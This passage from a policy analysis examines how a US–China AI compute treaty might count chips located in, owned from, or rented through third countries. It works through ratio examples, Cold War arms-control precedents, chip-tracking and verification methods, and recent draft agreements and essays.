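15.7 million ÷ 1.12 million ≈ 14:1

The two figures also differ in date and method, since the first covers only clusters that researchers could find. The ownership figure is incomplete because Epoch AI could not assign the other 3.36 million chips, a sixth of the world's stock, to a major company or to China. These chips belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The ratio would be 17:1 if all of them were American and 3.5:1 if all were Chinese. Neither extreme is likely, but an ownership rule would need records of who owns these chips.

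Counting smuggled and rented chips changes the ratio by a similar amount. The 1.12 million figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what China had from legal imports and its own factories, so it probably leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips lowers the ratio from 14:1 to 8.8:1. Also adding the roughly 900,000 chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers it to 5.9:1, or to 5.5:1 if American companies own all the rented chips and these are subtracted from the American total.

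In April 2026, AI Frontiers put the US–China ratio at roughly 10:1, and probably between 9:1 and 12:1. It defines a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by effectiveness, which could mean either the chips located in the country or the chips its companies own. The ratio is also uncertain because estimates of Chinese production differ. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000.

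*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also uses a national ratio of about 9:1, but estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. The laboratory ratio is lower because the United States divides its chips among more large developers. If China pooled its chips for one project and American companies did not, the national ratio would overstate the American advantage in that project.

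The Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios use a different counting rule for each country. They compare compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies | 7:1 | 5:1 | 3:1 |
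| Washington strictly enforces controls on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12:1 | 17:1 | 5:1 |

This comparison suits a study of how American controls affect Chinese firms. It would be lopsided as a treaty rule, because Microsoft's chips in Ireland would count for neither country while ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia would count as Chinese. It could also count chips twice, since any that a Chinese firm rented from Amazon in Virginia would count as American by location and Chinese by user.

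### One example under every rule

Real data are too patchy to compare the rules cleanly, so the example below uses invented units of compute. It assumes that American companies own and use the chips they operate in the Gulf and in allied countries.

| Chips | Units |
|---|---|
| On American soil | 70 |
| American-owned, on allied soil | 10 |
| Allied-owned | 6 |
| American-operated, in the Gulf | 4 |
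| In Southeast Asia, rented to Chinese firms by local owners | 3 |
| In China | 8 |

| Counting rule | American total | Chinese total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 70 | 8 | 8.75:1 |
| Ownership | 84 | 8 | 10.5:1 |
| Access | 84 | 11 | 7.6:1 |
| Blocs, including the Gulf | 90 | 11 | 8.2:1 |
| Rhodium's mixed rule | 70 | 11 | 6.4:1 |

The production test has no row because it measures factory output instead of installed chips.

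Counting every American partner produces a lower ratio than counting only computing power on American soil. The bloc rule increases the American total by 20 units, or 29 percent, and the Chinese total by only 3 units, or 38 percent. China's total is so small that a modest number of rented chips raises it by a larger percentage than a much larger number of allied chips raises the American total.

The ratios also depend on who is assumed to own and use the units. If European banks used the 10 American-owned units in allied countries, the access ratio would fall to 6.7:1. If an Emirati company owned the 4 units in the Gulf, the ownership ratio would fall to 10:1.

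Such differences could decide export policy. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants Washington to approve chip sales to China only while American AI data-center compute is at least ten times China's. In the example, sales could continue under the ownership rule but would stop under any of the others. AI Frontiers recommends a target of 8:1 or 9:1 instead, which the ratio would meet under the location rule but not under the access rule. It also warns that with a yearly official estimate, one mistake would cause orders to be wrongly approved or blocked for a year.

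### Why lower ceilings make outsiders matter more

Suppose a treaty limited each country to 20 units on its own soil. The United States would shut down 50 of its 70 units, and China would build up from 8 to 20. The treaty would then record parity, but chips in other countries would still be running:

American side: 20 + 10 + 6 + 4 = 40

Chinese side: 20 + 3 = 23

The real ratio between the two sides would be about 1.7:1. The higher the ceiling, the closer the ratio would be to parity.

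| Ceiling for each country | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 73 | 1.2:1 |
| 40 | 60 | 43 | 1.4:1 |
| 20 | 40 | 23 | 1.7:1 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 | 2.3:1 |

The American side has 20 units outside the treaty in every row. They equal 29 percent of a ceiling of 70 and twice a ceiling of 10, so they matter more as the ceiling falls. The INF talks had the same problem. The 162 British and French missiles would have made up 22 percent of the Western total if the United States deployed 572 missiles, and all of it if the United States deployed none.

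The table assumes that nobody moves any chips. If American companies shipped the 50 surplus units to Canada instead of shutting them down, the two sides would have 90 and 23 units, a ratio of 3.9:1. The United States would meet its ceiling without losing any compute. Companies would want to move more chips if the ceiling were lower.

Equal ceilings based on ownership or use would leave a smaller gap than ceilings based on location. If each country's companies could own 20 units anywhere in the world, the American side would have 26 units, including the 6 its allies own, and the Chinese side would have 23, including the 3 it rents. If each country's companies could use 20 units, the totals would be 26 and 20. China would therefore have good reason to oppose the location test in a treaty with low equal ceilings, even though that test is the easiest to check.

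### Five ways to deal with third countries

The earlier treaties suggest several ways to handle countries outside the agreement. These approaches differ most in whose consent they require and how much inspectors must see outside the United States and China.

| Option | Who must agree | Checks needed in third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out and ban evasion through them | United States and China | Shipping records, plus rental records if the ban covers renting |
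| Leave them out but reserve a right to match their growth | United States and China | An agreed yearly estimate for each country on a list |
| Set ceilings for groups of countries | Every member of each group | Data exchanges and inspections in every member |
| Rely on separate national declarations | Each declaring government | Whatever each government offers |
| Apply one limit to everyone | Nearly every government with many chips | Inspections wherever there are significant numbers of chips |

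Exclusion with a non-circumvention clause would suit Washington best. With ceilings of 20, it would leave 20 units uncounted on the American side and only 3 on the Chinese side. The allies would like it too, because it would not limit their chips. The clause would at least have to forbid the United States from moving its 50 surplus units to Canada. But SALT II and START left room for existing American cooperation with Britain, and a similar exception for existing cloud contracts would protect much of what American companies do abroad. A ban on transfers would also fail to stop OpenAI from renting new chips in Abu Dhabi. To prevent that, the clause would have to limit what each party's companies rent abroad, and inspectors would need to see the same contracts as under an access test.

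China might accept exclusion if it could match any growth outside the treaty, a right the Soviet Union claimed for its submarines in 1972. If uncounted computing power on the American side grew from 20 units to 30, China's ceiling would also rise from 20 to 30. The American side would then have 50 units and China 33, leaving the gap unchanged at 17. American companies could get around the rule by building in countries that were not on the list.

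The allies would not have to sign such a deal, but it would affect them, because each new French data center would allow China to build another and so give Washington a reason to discourage Paris from building it. The parties would also need to agree on how much compute the allies had, and such estimates can vary widely. In 1983, estimates of British and French warheads ranged from 226 to 434. If both parties had the right to raise their ceilings in this way, a single data center could allow both to do so. Beijing could count the chips Tencent leases in Japan as new compute on allied soil, while Washington could count them as new Chinese compute.

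Group ceilings would give China parity, which it would not get if allies were left out of the count. If each group could have 40 units, the American group would have to cut its total from 90, while China could have 37 at home and 3 abroad. Washington would have to negotiate with its allies over how to share the 40, as NATO's members did over tanks. An American company's data center in Ireland might count against Ireland's share.

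China has no group comparable to the American one. Malaysia hosts chips that Chinese firms rent, but it would be unlikely to sign a treaty as China's ally. Either party could evade group ceilings by building in a country outside both groups. If the Gulf states left the American group, its remaining members could build 4 more units.

A less formal option, modeled on West Germany's promise to scrap its Pershing IA missiles, is for Japan, Britain and the Emirates each to announce a limit on the AI compute on their soil, outside the treaty. This would give China some reassurance, and the United States would again avoid bargaining over its allies' property. But these governments would be limiting an industry they want to attract, whereas West Germany gave up an aging weapon. A later government could withdraw the promise, and companies could build in a country that hadn't made one. Declarations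 would work best where a few large sites hold most of the chips, as they may in the Emirates.

Setting the same cap on computing power for every country would remove the need to decide who is an ally, but it could leave China worse off. If the United States and five friendly countries each built up to a cap of 20 units, they would have 120 in total, compared with China's 23. A uniform limit on how chips are used, such as a maximum size for training runs, would work better. It could apply equally in Texas, Shenzhen and Abu Dhabi, so nobody would have to assign the chips to a side. China would gain the most, because the United States could no longer use its larger stock to train larger models. A developer could evade the limit by training in a country that had not joined or at a site that inspectors had missed.

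### Checking chips outside the two parties

Inspectors would need a host government's permission to enter its data centers, but they could learn a lot before asking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret buildings. Makers and sellers could report where new chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if this tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

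Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm that a chip has stayed where its owner says it is. Inspectors could visit the building, count the chips and install cameras. Or the chip could prove its position by exchanging timed signals with known servers, much as BIS suggested under the Diffusion Rule. This method needs no physical access and might reveal only the chip's general area. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. The method would also require new chips or an added processor beside existing ones.

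Neither method identifies the user, so an access test would also require the host government to let foreign inspectors see commercial contracts. The US government could demand those contracts from American cloud companies, but a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants would be under the Malaysian government's authority.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public search located facilities holding about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. An intelligence agency could presumably find more.

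A hidden site would affect the ratio much more if it belonged to China. Suppose one country hid 500,000 H100-equivalents in 50 sites of 10,000 each. Epoch AI's ownership ratio would fall from 14:1 to 9.7:1 if the sites were Chinese, but would rise only to 14.5:1 if they were American. At today's unequal levels, Washington would therefore have more reason than Beijing to insist on thorough searches in Southeast Asia. If both countries were held to the same low ceiling, they would have similar reasons to search.

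Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating compute in fewer countries makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to cooperate. Export controls could help concentrate it. But this would disadvantage countries that want their own data centers, and a treaty that required Thailand or Brazil to go without chips would have to offer them something in return.

### What current proposals do about third countries

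Most draft AI agreements focus on chips in member countries. Koopmanschap and Barten compared enforcement measures in eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only one restricts cloud access for non-member countries. Without such a restriction, a government could stay out of the agreement, import no chips and still rent as many as it wanted through the cloud.

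The exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that aims to include every country. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitor runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

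That last limit is strict but fits the thresholds. Running at half their theoretical 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. The limit would be very hard to enforce by satellite, because the smallest sites that satellites reliably detect hold about 600 times as many chips.

The draft agreement doesn't use a ratio, so it doesn't have to decide which country's total includes chips in Abu Dhabi. Its difficulty is getting other countries to consent. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, though they could add others. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks. Members would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, sanction those that resisted, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. Scher and colleagues reason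 that a deal between only the two leaders would last until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. This is a good argument for including everyone, but countries with no seat on the council would be accepting limits set by their strongest competitors. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead under it.

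*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a softer form of pressure, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Governments that could not make their own chips would therefore have a strong reason to admit inspectors. But the paper also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs in a joint project. China could then reasonably count all the project's chips as one total, wherever they were.

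*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China. According to *5 plan a scenarios*, a commentary on it, the plan would concentrate compute in particular countries outside the deal, under military watch. These countries would be neutral hosts. A rule that counts chips by location would count theirs for neither party, so the parties would have to divide the right to use them.

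Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the scenario has no procedure for settling disagreements over permitted uses of compute. If only two countries vote, they can deadlock, and neither is likely to let other nations cast the deciding vote. One of the scenario's writers replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation and invited suggestions for a better one.

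If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept permanent second place, even equal ceilings by location might fail, because China would be behind, at 23 to 40, once it counted allied chips. It would probably want either group ceilings or a right to match allied growth. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to threaten trade restrictions. The threat would be stronger if Europe and Japan joined in, but that would also strengthen China's case for counting them with the United States.

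In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers in democratic countries first agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. This order makes sense if allied governments can agree faster, but China would be negotiating with a group that had already settled its terms.

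*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November follow-up, outlines laws for AI companies and contains no US–China compute ratio. Amodei now prefers blocking models that reach certain capability levels without adequate safeguards to capping the compute companies use for research. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he means the principles to apply to laws outside the United States too. A rule about models would avoid much of the counting problem, because a regulator could test a model without deciding whose chips had trained it. But governments would need to trust one another's tests, and a country with no such law could still host a developer that wanted to avoid testing.

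Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that Amodei says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require a deal. He favors caps on the compute used for AI research. If an international deal included such caps, negotiators would again have to decide whether chips in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia counted.

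Amodei wants coordination with China while keeping export controls. His September essay urged Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backed three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment in November.

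Such controls would change the starting point for any treaty. In the example, ending the 3 units of Chinese rentals would raise the access ratio from 7.6:1 to 10.5:1 before negotiations began. China would then be reluctant to accept the current ratio as a baseline.

President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, noted that Amodei himself conceded a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.
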